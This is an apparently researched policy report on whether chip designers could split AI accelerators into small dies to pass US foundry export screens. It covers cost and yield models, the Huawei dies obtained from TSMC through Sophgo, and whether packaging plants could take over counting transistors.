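Here y is the chance that one die attaches correctly, n is the number of dies, and s is the chance that the interposer then attaches correctly to the substrate. If y is 99% and s is 100%, waste raises the cost of the dies by about 11% when there are ten dies and 26% when there are 23.

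Combining this with the die yield formula shows roughly where splitting stops saving money. The table is for a product with 800 mm² of circuits and 0.1 defects per square centimetre. It adds 10% to the area of the split versions for links, as Feng and Ma do, and assumes that 99% of attachments succeed.

| Number of dies | Wafer area per working product, mm² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,390 |
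| 3 | 1,220 |
| 5 | 1,100 |
| 9 | 1,060 |
| 23 | 1,150 |
| 64 | 1,700 |

Most of the silicon saving comes from the first few cuts. Silicon use is lowest at nine or ten dies, but five dies use only 4% more. Even 23 dies need much less silicon than one large die, but by 64 the saving has almost disappeared.

The table leaves out the cost of the package, which lowers the best number of chiplets. Feng and Ma estimate that for a 900 mm² product at 7 nm, packaging on an interposer costs about as much as the dies. They conclude that two or three chiplets are usually enough. Going from three to five saves less than another 10% in defects on an 800 mm² product at 5 nm, while the overheads grow.

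A more recent model favours smaller chiplets. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025) finds that an 800 mm² design on a 3 nm process is cheapest as nine chiplets of 88 mm². But it assumes 0.5 defects per square centimetre, which favours small dies. Feng and Ma used 0.13 when they checked their model against AMD's 7 nm processors. On a 40 nm process, where silicon is cheap, *CATCH* finds that four chiplets cost least.

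Both models assume that a defect in a critical area ruins the die. If the maker can switch off the faulty parts and still use the die, the single 800 mm² die could need as little as 850 mm² of wafer. That is less than any of the split versions need, so splitting would cost money.

Imperfect testing adds another loss. If 90% of dies are good and the test catches 95% of the bad ones, about one in 180 of the dies that pass is bad, and 12% of 23-die packages would contain at least one bad die. Graening and colleagues find that with 16 chiplets on a new process, a test that catches only half the faults is the most expensive choice, because so many finished assemblies are scrapped. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) examines adding spare chiplets so that a package can still work with one bad die.

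An attachment yield of 99% per die may be too pessimistic for an experienced packaging company. Mishty and Sadi cite a TSMC report that attachment yields can approach 100%. At 99.9% per die, 98% of 23-die packages would be good. With near-perfect attachment, the package for their 60-die design costs 1.28 times as much as one for a single die, compared with 1.62 times at 99%. For the 112-die design, the ratio is 1.63 with near-perfect attachment and 2.46 at 99%.

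### Which AI work tolerates slow links

Links matter least when a die can do a lot of arithmetic on each number it receives, as when multiplying two square grids of numbers. Doubling the width and height of both grids gives four times as many numbers but eight times as much arithmetic, so larger multiplications need less communication per operation. Mishty and Sadi describe a way of dividing the work in which each die receives some rows of one grid and some columns of the other, then computes its own block of the answer without exchanging intermediate results with other dies.

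In simulations by Ibáñez Bolado and colleagues, matrix multiplication on 64 dies with the best network was about as fast as on a single die. A graph search program, which accesses memory unpredictably, gained little from using more than 16 dies.

Training and prefill (processing the prompt) should be affected least, because both involve large matrix multiplications. Decoding for a single user is harder to divide because each step involves little arithmetic and the dies have to wait for one another, much as they did in Simba. Serving many users together helps by making the multiplications larger. If a model is small enough to fit in the memory beside one die, each die can run its own copy and link speed hardly matters. These conclusions are partly inferred, since none of these studies measured how link speed affects a large language model.

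### Whom the penalty would deter

A company that can buy large dies has no reason to go far beyond the commercial optimum, which is between two and nine dies in these models. Using 23 dies would only make the product slower and create more scrap.

A company that cannot get large dies will compare the split accelerator with whatever else it can obtain. An H100 split into three dies, enough to stay under a limit of 30 billion transistors per die, would lose almost no speed, and 97% of packages would survive assembly. If the ten-die version ran at 80% of full speed, as the simulated 16-die mesh did, and 90% of packages were good, the company would get about 72% of the performance it would have without these losses. It could make up the difference by ordering 1.4 times as many dies.

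A B200 split into 23 dies might run at 70% of the unsplit chip's speed, a reasonable guess between the results for 16 and 64 dies. If 79% of packages work, the company would need about 1.8 times as many dies to make up for the lost speed and failed packages. It would also spend more on packaging and electricity, but better die yields would recover some of the money. The extra expense is tolerable for a government or a large AI company with no legal source of comparable chips.

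The penalty could be much higher for a company without a skilled design team or access to advanced packaging. A simple ring would more than halve the speed of a 16-die product. Slow links have a similar effect. In Nvidia's simulation, links running at 384 gigabytes per second caused a 57% loss with only four modules.

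## Has anyone kept dies small to pass a screen?

As of early December 2026, there was no public case of a designer keeping dies small to pass a foundry's checks. Companies have openly designed products to fit US limits and weakened designs so that TSMC could keep making them. In one large diversion of dies to Huawei, someone reportedly hid the real buyer, but those dies were big enough for a foundry to stop without knowing how they would be packaged.

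### Products built to fit the limits

Nvidia has designed products around the US limits more openly than anyone. After the October 2022 rule, it made the A800 and H800 for China, which complied by having slower connections to other chips. TechPowerUp lists the H20, L20 and L2 as their successors. After BIS dropped its bandwidth test in 2023, Nvidia had to reduce arithmetic speed too, so the H20's TPP is just under one of the limits.

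For the H20, Nvidia kept the large Hopper die and lowered the performance, which is close to the opposite of splitting the silicon into smaller dies while keeping the performance.

A January 2026 BIS policy gives designers less reason to make special versions for China. BIS now considers licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 that also meet a memory bandwidth limit. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a design made solely for export does not qualify. The rule also caps shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to US customers (Federal Register, 2026). BIS fitted the limit to existing products, such as Nvidia's H200.

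### Weaker designs for TSMC

Chinese designers had another reason to change their products: to keep access to a foundry. Biren, one of the more promising Chinese rivals to Nvidia, concluded within weeks of the October 2022 rule that TSMC could keep making its chips, according to The Star's *Chinese chip startup shows key gap in Biden export curbs* (2022).

Biren's leading product, the BR100, has two compute dies. SemiAnalysis' *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* reports that the company cut the number of BLink connections, which join one accelerator to another, from eight to seven. The 2022 limit on communication was 600 gigabytes per second. The BR104, a smaller product with about half the BR100's specifications, has 256 gigabytes per second of BLink bandwidth and another 128 over CXL, a standard connection. If the BR100 has twice the BLink bandwidth and the same CXL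 bandwidth, its total would be 640 gigabytes per second with eight links and 576 with seven, so removing one link would have been enough to get under the limit.

SemiAnalysis also pointed out that the rule did not specify whether the limit applied to dies or to packages. Counting each die separately makes the arithmetic limit easier to meet but the communication limit harder, because traffic between dies in the same package then counts. The link between the BR100's two dies carries 896 gigabytes per second, so each die alone would have been over the limit. Biren's change brought the chip under the limit only if BIS counted the package.

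SemiAnalysis called this evasion, although a product that really is below a limit complies with it. Biren also did not split the chip to pass the screen, since it had chosen a two-die design before the limits existed. SemiAnalysis puts even the BR104, which is half a BR100, firmly above the arithmetic limit. A year later BIS dropped the bandwidth test, so removing a link no longer helped.

Two other Chinese designers, MetaX and Enflame, responded to the 2023 rule by submitting weaker designs to TSMC late that year. Bloomberg Law's *China AI Chipmakers Downgrade Designs to Keep TSMC Access* (2024) summarises the Reuters report, which relied on four people with knowledge of the matter. Neither company responded to Reuters. Both had marketed their chips as comparable to Nvidia's. Asia Times identifies MetaX's weaker product as the C280 and says its more advanced C500 had sold out in early 2024.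 Public reporting does not establish whether the companies slowed the chips, shrank the dies or both.

This kind of business seems to have continued until November 2026. The Straits Times reports that TSMC could previously check the computing power of certain Chinese designs to see whether they fell outside the controls. According to the Korean outlet iNews24, which summarises the Financial Times, some Chinese companies obtained chips without a licence after independent packaging and testing firms confirmed the products were not restricted.

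A weakened design can look the same to a foundry as one piece of a split accelerator, but no public evidence suggests that MetaX or Enflame later joined several of their dies.

### How TSMC-made dies reached Huawei

Huawei is on a US restricted trade list, so suppliers need a licence to sell it anything covered by the export rules. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm* notes that Sophgo denied any link to Huawei.

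Reuters, citing two unnamed people, later reported how the design reached TSMC. According to TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip*, Huawei could no longer work with TSMC because of sanctions, so it gave its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC. The chip closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made. John Moolenaar, who chairs a US congressional committee on China, goes further and calls Sophgo a Huawei front company. In a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *AI Chipmaker End-User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes* (2026), he dates the exports to 2023 and 2024.

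Huawei used one of these dies in the Ascend 910B and two, in the same package, in the Ascend 910C. In October 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* reported that TechInsights had opened several 910C samples and traced their dies to TSMC. The samples also contained parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older type of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC had cut off Sophgo a year earlier, so Huawei was probably still using dies it had in stock. The samples prove that Huawei used TSMC's dies in the 910C, but there are too few to show what share of production used them.

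### How many dies Huawei obtained

A teardown can identify who made a die, but not how many dies that company shipped. TSMC has not published a count, and outside estimates differ widely.

SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* gave an early, low figure of "thousands of leading edge wafers", obtained through Sophgo, the related company Bitmain and many other Chinese design firms. Outside estimates put the die at about 665 mm², and a standard 300 mm wafer fits about 80 dies of that size. Even 9,000 wafers would therefore have produced at most 720,000 dies, including defective ones.

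Later figures are much higher. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei AI processor* repeats an April 2025 Reuters report that TSMC had made nearly 3 million of the chips. Reuters attributed this number to Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND. Moolenaar's letter mentions "millions" of dies. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* says there were enough dies for about a million two-die processors, or about 2 million dies if none were lost in packaging.

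Three million dies would need at least 37,000 wafers, several times the early estimate. SemiAnalysis considered the diversion small beside the tens of thousands of wafers that Huawei had ordered from SMIC, China's leading foundry. If the later figure is right, TSMC supplied a similar number of wafers, and perhaps more working dies, because SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes SMIC's yields on its 7 nm-class processes as poor.

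### The possible penalty

The US Commerce Department investigated TSMC's work for Sophgo. In April 2025, the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip* carried a Reuters report that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply orders worth at least $500 million. Spread over 3 million dies, that is about $170 each.

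No penalty or settlement had become public by early December 2026. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) calls that February penalty the second-highest in BIS's history. A billion-dollar settlement with TSMC before then would have been very hard to miss. A case can stay open for years, so the lack of a penalty does not mean investigators cleared TSMC.

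### What the checks missed

The clearest failure was in identifying the customer. Huawei needed a licence for these dies whatever their size or speed, so TSMC should have refused the order if it had known who they were for. SemiAnalysis blames weak vetting of end customers. CSIS likewise treats the case as an example of Chinese firms using shell companies and intermediary designers.

Someone probably also got the performance wrong. The Ascend 910C is usually credited with about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, or 6,200 for each die, above the main limit of 4,800. Sophgo is a Chinese company, so an accurate performance figure should have stopped its orders from late 2023 onward even if it had no connection to Huawei. What Sophgo told TSMC about the chip is not public.

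Die size would have been a useful warning. At 665 mm², the die is more than three-quarters of the largest size that a lithography machine can print. No reliable transistor count is public, but a 7 nm process can fit about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre. Under BIS's area method, the die would count as having about 60 billion transistors, twice the basic limit in the 2025 rule. If it reached 78% of theoretical density, as Apple's A14 did, it would have about 47 billion, still far above the limit.

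The die was probably not designed to stay under the 50 billion threshold in BIS's Red Flag 19, although its figure of 47 billion is slightly lower. Huawei was obtaining the dies in 2023, and BIS introduced the flag only in October of that year. The die also resembled a much older Huawei product.

The Huawei case matches only half of what regulators fear about chiplets. Huawei joined two dies after they left the foundry, and TSMC could not see that happen. But each die was already powerful enough to restrict, and Huawei sold an accelerator that used only one. A limit on each die would have caught these dies if TSMC had applied it to accurate figures.

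The first US response did not depend on die size either. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips at 7 nm and below to China, Evertiq reports. *Export control breach reveals China's continuing struggle*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that researches China, says the order applied to all Chinese customers. TrendForce's *Biden Tightens Control on 14/16nm Chip Exports* (2025) reports that the United States added Sophgo to its trade blacklist in January 2025, at about the same time as BIS introduced the 30-billion-transistor limit.

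### The evidence for deliberate splitting

In January 2025, BIS gave the example of a customer who has small dies packaged elsewhere to explain a weakness in the old warning sign. The example didn't describe a particular company, but it is one of two official steps that people sometimes read as signs that splitting has happened.

The other is the rule of November 2026. 이 presents it as a response to front companies that split transistor counts, but the Bureau of Industry and Security is less specific, saying in the rule that the change gives the government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip production in third countries. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and 이 also connects the rule to that scandal. 이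 may be right about what the rule will prevent, but the rule is not evidence that front companies had already split transistor counts.

The evidence is better on how Chinese designers reacted to the 2025 rule. TSMC stopped shipping chips at 16 nm and below unless a government-approved firm packaged them and certified the result. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC bans more chip sales to China* reports that many Chinese companies moved their packaging to keep access to TSMC. CSIS reports that TSMC also halted orders packaged at Chinese plants, even plants run by approved firms. The packaging company had to count every logic die in the package, so cheating would have required a false count as well as small dies.

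Companies evading the rules also had easier options than splitting a die. Splitting requires a new design, fast die-to-die links and a packaging company that will keep quiet, whereas Huawei reportedly obtained large dies by having another company place the order. Buyers could also get finished accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy AI chips* cites a claim that such subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips before BIS issued new guidance on May 31, 2026. Few companies have a reason to build an accelerator from disguised parts while finished ones are available.

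These are reasons to think that splitting has been rare, but the lack of a known case adds only a little evidence. TechInsights found the TSMC die because Huawei sold the Ascend 910B and a laboratory could get one. An accelerator that a company or government kept in its own data centres might never reach a laboratory. If one did, a teardown would easily reveal ten TSMC dies in one package, but not what the designer had told TSMC, and ordinary commercial products look much the same.

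It is also unclear how carefully foundries were checking dies. House Select Committee on China chairman Moolenaar wrote in August 2026 that BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion rule had left doubt about whether foundries still had to make the required checks before sending unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China. Many in the industry apparently assumed the checks were still required. A foundry that disagreed would have had less reason to ask about small dies, and its customers would have had less reason to design them.

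A new accelerator usually takes a couple of years to design and manufacture, so a company that began splitting its processor in response to the January 2025 rule might only now be receiving its first dies. The November 2026 rule makes splitting less attractive for a Chinese company, which now needs a licence for advanced logic of any size. It may make splitting more attractive to a front company in a country where BIS still accepts the transistor count.

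Proving that a company kept dies small to pass a screen would probably require documents, such as a statement to the foundry that a die was a complete product, along with packaging plans that joined several of them. A design with many more dies than made commercial sense, such as 23 where cost models favour two to nine, could be a clue. A die with slightly fewer than 30 billion transistors would be a much weaker clue, since Apple's M4, a consumer chip, has nearly as many.

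## Can packaging plants take over the count?

Packaging plants could take over most of the count today. They see how many dies go into each product, and one company, TSMC, packages the great majority of leading accelerators. The rest is harder to cover because the work is spread across more companies and countries, including Chinese companies that US law has little power over.

### What a packaging plant can see

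Before a plant can assemble a package, it needs a drawing that shows the size and position of every die. A machine then places the dies one at a time, so the plant has a record of how many it used. A designer can falsely tell a foundry that a die will sit alone in its package, but the packaging plant will know otherwise if it is mounting eight of them side by side. Staff can also tell the kinds of die apart by their size and contacts, and they know whether a product has high-bandwidth memory because they attach the stacks.

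AMD's MI300X shows how much this helps. A foundry that examines only one of its compute dies would find it not much larger than a phone processor. The packaging plant handles eight of those dies, four much larger input/output dies and eight memory stacks, all for one product. It can recognise an accelerator without an accurate transistor count. If its staff wrongly assumed that all 2,400 mm² of logic came from TSMC's older 7 nm family, with about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, they would estimate 216 billion transistors. AMD's own figure is 153 billion, but both are at least five times the 30 billion limit in the US foundry due diligence rule.

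After assembly, the packaging company or a specialist test firm switches the package on and runs a test program. This is the first chance to measure the complete product, including its clock speed. However, the program normally comes from the designer, who could write it to run the chip slowly or leave some of the arithmetic circuits idle. A chip that passes may therefore be capable of more than the test measured.

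A packaging-only plant still depends on the foundry when a product is near a transistor limit, because the plant may not have the design file or know which process the foundry used. SIA's *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association On The Interim Final Rule* (2025) asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to let foundries ship dies to approved packaging companies without a prior statement about the transistor count. Such a statement is of doubtful value because it can only describe a planned package, but without it the dies would have left the foundry before anyone had attested to the product's count.

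SIA also pointed out that a firm that only tests chips cannot check their transistor count. BIS's list of approved companies includes some whose main business is testing, such as Ardentec and Doosan Tesna, so fewer firms could do the counting than are on the list.

The packaging company may not know the final customer either. It works for the designer or the foundry and ships the finished packages wherever that client directs. If the packages go to a distributor's warehouse, the company can report exactly how many accelerators it made but not who will use them.

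### Who packages accelerators

TSMC leads by a wide margin, and its capacity is growing quickly. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese news report, puts the company's CoWoS capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) relays market talk of at least 200,000 a month in 2027.

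These numbers are unofficial, but they agree well with a Morgan Stanley forecast of demand. According to 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, the bank expects major customers to need 1.384 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 2.682 million in 2027, or about 115,000 and 224,000 a month. Nvidia's orders grow in this forecast, but its share falls from 56% to 45%, so TSMC will have more work from other designers to check.

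DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them. Other companies would package the remaining 3.7 million or so. By comparison, Huawei obtained nearly 3 million dies through Sophgo by the highest estimate, and each Ascend 910C needed two.

Much of the other firms' growth comes from work that TSMC has no room for. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, still described CoWoS capacity as extremely tight in July (Wang, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, 2026). Because TSMC gives accelerators priority, makers of server processors are taking their orders for similar packaging to ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor. DIGITIMES expects ASE and SPIL to overtake Amkor in this kind of capacity for the first time in 2027 (*伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor*,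 2026).

| Company | Home | Position in advanced packaging, 2026 | On BIS's first approved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | Packages most leading accelerators with CoWoS | Yes |
| ASE, with SPIL | Taiwan | CoWoS-like packaging, increasingly for server processors | ASE yes, SPIL not by name |
| Amkor | United States | CoWoS-like packaging, and a partner of TSMC in Arizona | Yes |
| Intel | United States | EMIB silicon bridges, a rival to CoWoS | Yes |
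| Samsung | South Korea | I-Cube, another rival | Yes |
| JCET | China | Trying to catch up | No |
| Tongfu | China | Packages AMD processors and is developing chiplet packaging | No |

DIGITIMES's forecast implies a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 7,360 to 7,560 for high-end accelerator packaging, depending on how the other firms divide their share. That is roughly four times the level at which US authorities call a market highly concentrated. Accelerator packaging is about as concentrated as die manufacturing because TSMC dominates both.

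More companies can package chips than can make the most advanced logic dies. TSMC, Samsung and Intel run the most advanced logic processes, and China's SMIC is some generations behind. BIS's first approved list alone has 24 packaging and testing companies, none of them Chinese. Most of the 24 do not package leading accelerators, but several could assemble a simpler multi-die product.

Outside packaging companies may also have more trouble recognising accelerators than TSMC does. If they take on more server processors, some of their most complex products will be non-AI chips with many logic dies. Even TSMC's CoWoS lines now handle Nvidia's general-purpose Vera processor and its network switch chips. High-bandwidth memory is a better sign of an accelerator than the number of logic dies, because few server processors have any in the package.

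### When dies leave the foundry

A foundry can ship whole wafers or cut dies to another company. The foundry knows how many it shipped, and the packaging company knows how many it received and used, but a missing batch will be noticed only if someone compares their records. Before the dies are packaged, the designer may take delivery itself, store some of them, or divide them between two packaging companies and tell each about only one product.

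A foundry that also does the packaging knows the process, the area of each die and the number of dies in each package, so the designer cannot pass off one piece of an accelerator as a complete chip. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that even a foundry that packages and tests a chip may be unable to determine its speed.

If a government required foundries to package all their own advanced logic, TSMC would have nowhere near enough packaging capacity, since it makes far more dies for phones, computers and networking equipment than for accelerators. Limiting the requirement to accelerators would bring back the original problem, because the foundry would have to know which dies were for accelerators before releasing any.

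TSMC is instead working more closely with an outside company. Wang (2026), in *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand*, reports that TSMC and Amkor have signed a ten-year agreement to expand their work on advanced packaging in Arizona. The dies will still pass from one company to the other, but both are on BIS's approved list and the work will take place under US jurisdiction.

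A foundry can also influence packaging done by other companies. Many Chinese designers moved their packaging in 2025 because TSMC would release advanced dies only to approved companies.

TSMC also ruled out Chinese plants owned by approved companies, which was a reasonable precaution. In March 2025, SIA was still asking BIS to clarify that a parent company's approval covered its subsidiaries and plants in China. The answer mattered to large firms too, since SPIL is on the list only if ASE's approval extends to it.

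The designers went to these packaging companies only because TSMC would not release the dies they needed unless a company on the approved list packaged them. BIS ended the arrangement for Chinese designers in November 2026, but for almost two years it gave approved packaging companies some control over dies that might otherwise have gone to plants with no duty to count anything.

### Tongfu and the reach of US law

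The same method is much less effective when a packaging company already has customers and technology of its own. Tongfu Microelectronics, one of China's largest packaging companies, is the best-documented example. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, traces Tongfu's position to a 2016 sale. AMD sold an 85% stake in its only two packaging plants, in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of Tongfu for about $371 million. A Chinese state investment fund supplied roughly three-quarters of the money.

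AMD kept the other 15% and gave the two plants a permanent, free licence to its packaging technology. The plants may use it for any customer, and AMD cannot revoke the licence even if it sells its remaining shares. Packaging looked like routine factory work at the time, and the US committee that examines foreign investments did not review the sale.

Wilcox argues that US export controls, which apply to items as they move, cannot take back technology that a company gave away by contract nine years before BIS began approving packaging companies. The concern is based partly on a 2016 Tongfu filing that lists HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, as an important customer. The relationship was not improper, because the United States had not yet put Huawei on its restricted trade list, but it already existed when the plants changed hands.

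Wilcox is right about the know-how, but there are limits to what Tongfu can do with it. The licence covers only work at the two plants, and AMD described the licensed technology as what its packaging business already used. AMD's modern accelerators need much finer connections, and TSMC packages the MI300X. Tongfu would have had to develop or acquire the more advanced methods separately. Wilcox found no filing that shows Tongfu using AMD's technology for another customer, and Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

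Besides know-how, the plant needs dies to build an accelerator, and US controls cover dies that come from TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is located. That includes the Penang plant. The November 2026 rule kept BIS's exception for shipping restricted chips to factories that will finish them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). But companies with a Chinese parent cannot use this exception.

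AMD can keep using Tongfu to package ordinary processors that aren't restricted, because AMD is an approved designer and a foundry can accept its word that a processor is unrestricted. The rule is therefore narrower than Wilcox's description, which says that all shipments of advanced computing chips through unapproved packaging companies have required a licence since April 2025. AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from its joint venture with Tongfu in the first nine months of 2025. Wilcox thinks no other supplier could take on that volume for AMD's main processor lines, which would make sanctions against Tongfu expensive for an American company.

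The other inputs are memory and equipment. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes how BIS restricted both in December 2024. Exporters now need a licence to sell advanced high-bandwidth memory to China or to a Chinese-owned company elsewhere, and BIS will normally refuse it. Without that memory, an accelerator is idle much of the time because data reaches it too slowly.

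The equipment controls are narrower. They cover machines for making through-silicon vias, which are vertical connections through a die, but only the machines that BIS considers most useful for advanced memory. BIS deliberately left out machines for making older kinds of chips. These controls make it harder for China to produce its own high-bandwidth memory, but they do not stop a Chinese plant from joining logic dies.

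In Tongfu's case, US law reaches TSMC's dies and foreign memory much better than it reaches the company's skills. The law is weakest when all the work is done in China. If SMIC makes the dies and a Chinese company packages them with memory it already has, BIS may still claim authority over some of the equipment, but CSIS reports that the US government did not expect to enforce its expanded rules against Chinese firms operating in China.

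Chinese plants can already do some advanced packaging. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two large dies and high-bandwidth memory in one package, which TSMC did not assemble. Tongfu told investors in March 2026 that it was "actively deploying" chiplet packaging. But according to a Chinese securities report from the same month, cited by Wilcox, packaging limits the number of AI chips China can put to use more than die production does. Outsiders cannot easily check this because reliable public figures for advanced packaging capacity at JCET and Tongfu are hard to find. If the report is right, packaging plants would be a good place to count Chinese accelerators, provided that China agreed to admit inspectors.

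### More plants and more governments

The number of plants to watch is growing. Taiwan's largest packaging and testing companies plan to spend $14.6 billion on expansion (Wang 2026, *AI packaging race heats up*). To reduce their exposure to a conflict over Taiwan, ASE, SPIL and three smaller firms are adding capacity outside Taiwan and China, with much of the effort going into the United States and South-East Asia (Wang 2026, *Taiwan OSATs expand non-China capacity with US and SEA push*). Inspectors would need permission and cooperation from the government of each new country.

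Some of those governments may be difficult partners. In November 2026, BIS singled out five countries for their diversion risk, including Malaysia and Brazil. Both are home to companies on its first list of approved packagers, KESM in Malaysia and HT Micron in Brazil. Malaysia also hosts Tongfu's Penang plant and, Wilcox notes, has no system for reviewing foreign investments on security grounds.

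A new packaging line is easier to set up than a leading-edge foundry. Chen reports that equipment for TSMC's expansion takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, whereas building a foundry and mastering a new process takes years. A foundry at the newest nodes also needs lithography machines that only ASML makes, and no supplier dominates packaging to the same degree.

But matching TSMC has proved difficult. TSMC introduced CoWoS in 2011, and its rivals still share about a seventh of the market for high-end accelerators. A company trying to avoid inspectors might not need to match TSMC, because it could join logic dies on an organic substrate, as makers of server processors have done for years, and accept slower links. High-bandwidth memory is harder to do without, and attaching it requires much finer wiring than an ordinary organic substrate provides. A hidden line in an ordinary packaging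 plant would therefore probably produce accelerators that performed poorly for their size.

Inspectors could manage the volume by checking records. At 26 million accelerators a year, the industry would finish about 71,000 a day, far too many to examine by hand. CSIS reports that BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee all the exports it regulates. But with full access to TSMC's production records alone, inspectors could account for six out of seven high-end accelerators, and adding Amkor, ASE, Intel and Samsung would cover most of the rest.

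These advantages make packaging a better main place to count than the foundry, as long as the foundry helps. The foundry can refuse to release advanced dies except to plants that report what they build, much as TSMC did in 2025, and memory suppliers could set the same condition. That would put pressure on any plant that depends on their products, but not on a Chinese plant that gets its dies from SMIC and its memory from Chinese suppliers. Such a plant would have to report only if China required it.

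## What does a count of finished packages still miss?

Even if every packaging plant reported accurately, the US transistor count would leave out dies made on older processes. This is a modest problem because those dies do little arithmetic for their size. A larger problem is that no count of packages would show how many of them an operator later connects. Huawei, for example, has exceeded the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 by joining more than five times as many chips, using roughly four times the power.

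### What planar dies can do

The transistor count used by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excludes planar logic, so a 28 nm die of any size adds nothing to the total. If every logic die in a package is planar, the count is zero and the presumption that the chip falls under 3A090.a does not apply.

The main performance limit has no such exception, so a package with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a even if all its dies are planar. Performance density is less useful here because an all-planar package has no area that counts, so the formula divides by zero.

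Planar dies suit much of the supporting work in an accelerator, such as input/output and memory control. The research proposal *Manticore* (2020) puts four 222 mm² dies made at 22 nm on an interposer. Each die has 1,024 small processor cores, 27 MB of shared memory, a link to each of the other three dies, and a controller for its own stack of high-bandwidth memory. Together the controllers can read about 1 terabyte per second, compared with 3.35 for an H100. Much of that gap comes from Manticore's older generation of memory.

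A leading accelerator would still exceed the limit of 30 billion transistors if its supporting work moved to planar dies. In AMD's MI300X, the input/output dies probably hold about a fifth of the 153 billion transistors, so the compute dies alone have about four times the limit. A designer close to the limit would gain more, because all 30 billion counted transistors could be used for arithmetic instead of about 24 billion, an increase of 25%.

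Planar dies can do arithmetic too, but they need far more area. Nvidia's largest 28 nm processor, from the Maxwell generation, has about 13 million transistors per square millimetre. Volta, at 12 nm, has 26 million, and Hopper has 98 million.

Google's first TPU, which went into its data centres in 2015, shows what a 28 nm die can do. It reached 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of about 740, on at most 331 mm² and with a power rating of 75 W. Matching an H100's TPP would take 22 of these dies, with up to nine times as much silicon and a combined power rating of 1,650 W instead of 700 W. The increase in power is surprisingly small because the TPU did little except 8-bit integer arithmetic. Google built it to run models, not to train them, and its memory bandwidth was about a hundredth of the H100's.

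BIS could add planar dies to the count, but Chinese foundries already make them in volume, so the change would have little effect on a designer who can buy from those foundries.

A low count can also be misleading if someone takes the package apart. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) describe a trade in packages that combined high-bandwidth memory with a cheap 16 nm logic die. Exporters could legally ship these to China. Patel and his coauthors say buyers there could remove and reuse the memory, and they suspect that the makers used weak solder to make this easier. A packaging plant could count these products accurately and still report nothing of concern.

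### Stacking 14 nm logic with memory

Some Chinese engineers want to make up for older processes by stacking logic and memory. Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and senior figure in the China Semiconductor Industry Association, described the best-known plan in a November 2025 speech. According to Geopolitechs' translation, *Top Chinese chip expert*, Wei said that 14 nm logic bonded to 18 nm DRAM, the usual type of computer memory, could match Nvidia's 4 nm chips. Wei claimed that a computing centre built this way and capable of 10²¹ operations per second would use 85% less energy and cost 57% as much as a conventional design. The speech included no measurements to support this.

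Transistors at 14 nm normally have fins, so the US count would include Wei's logic dies. But the limit of 30 billion transistors is high for this node. At Volta's density, that many would fill about 1,160 mm², more than the largest die a lithography machine can print. TrendForce (2025) reports that Wei also wants a fully Chinese supply chain. The companies in it would have little reason to apply a US count.

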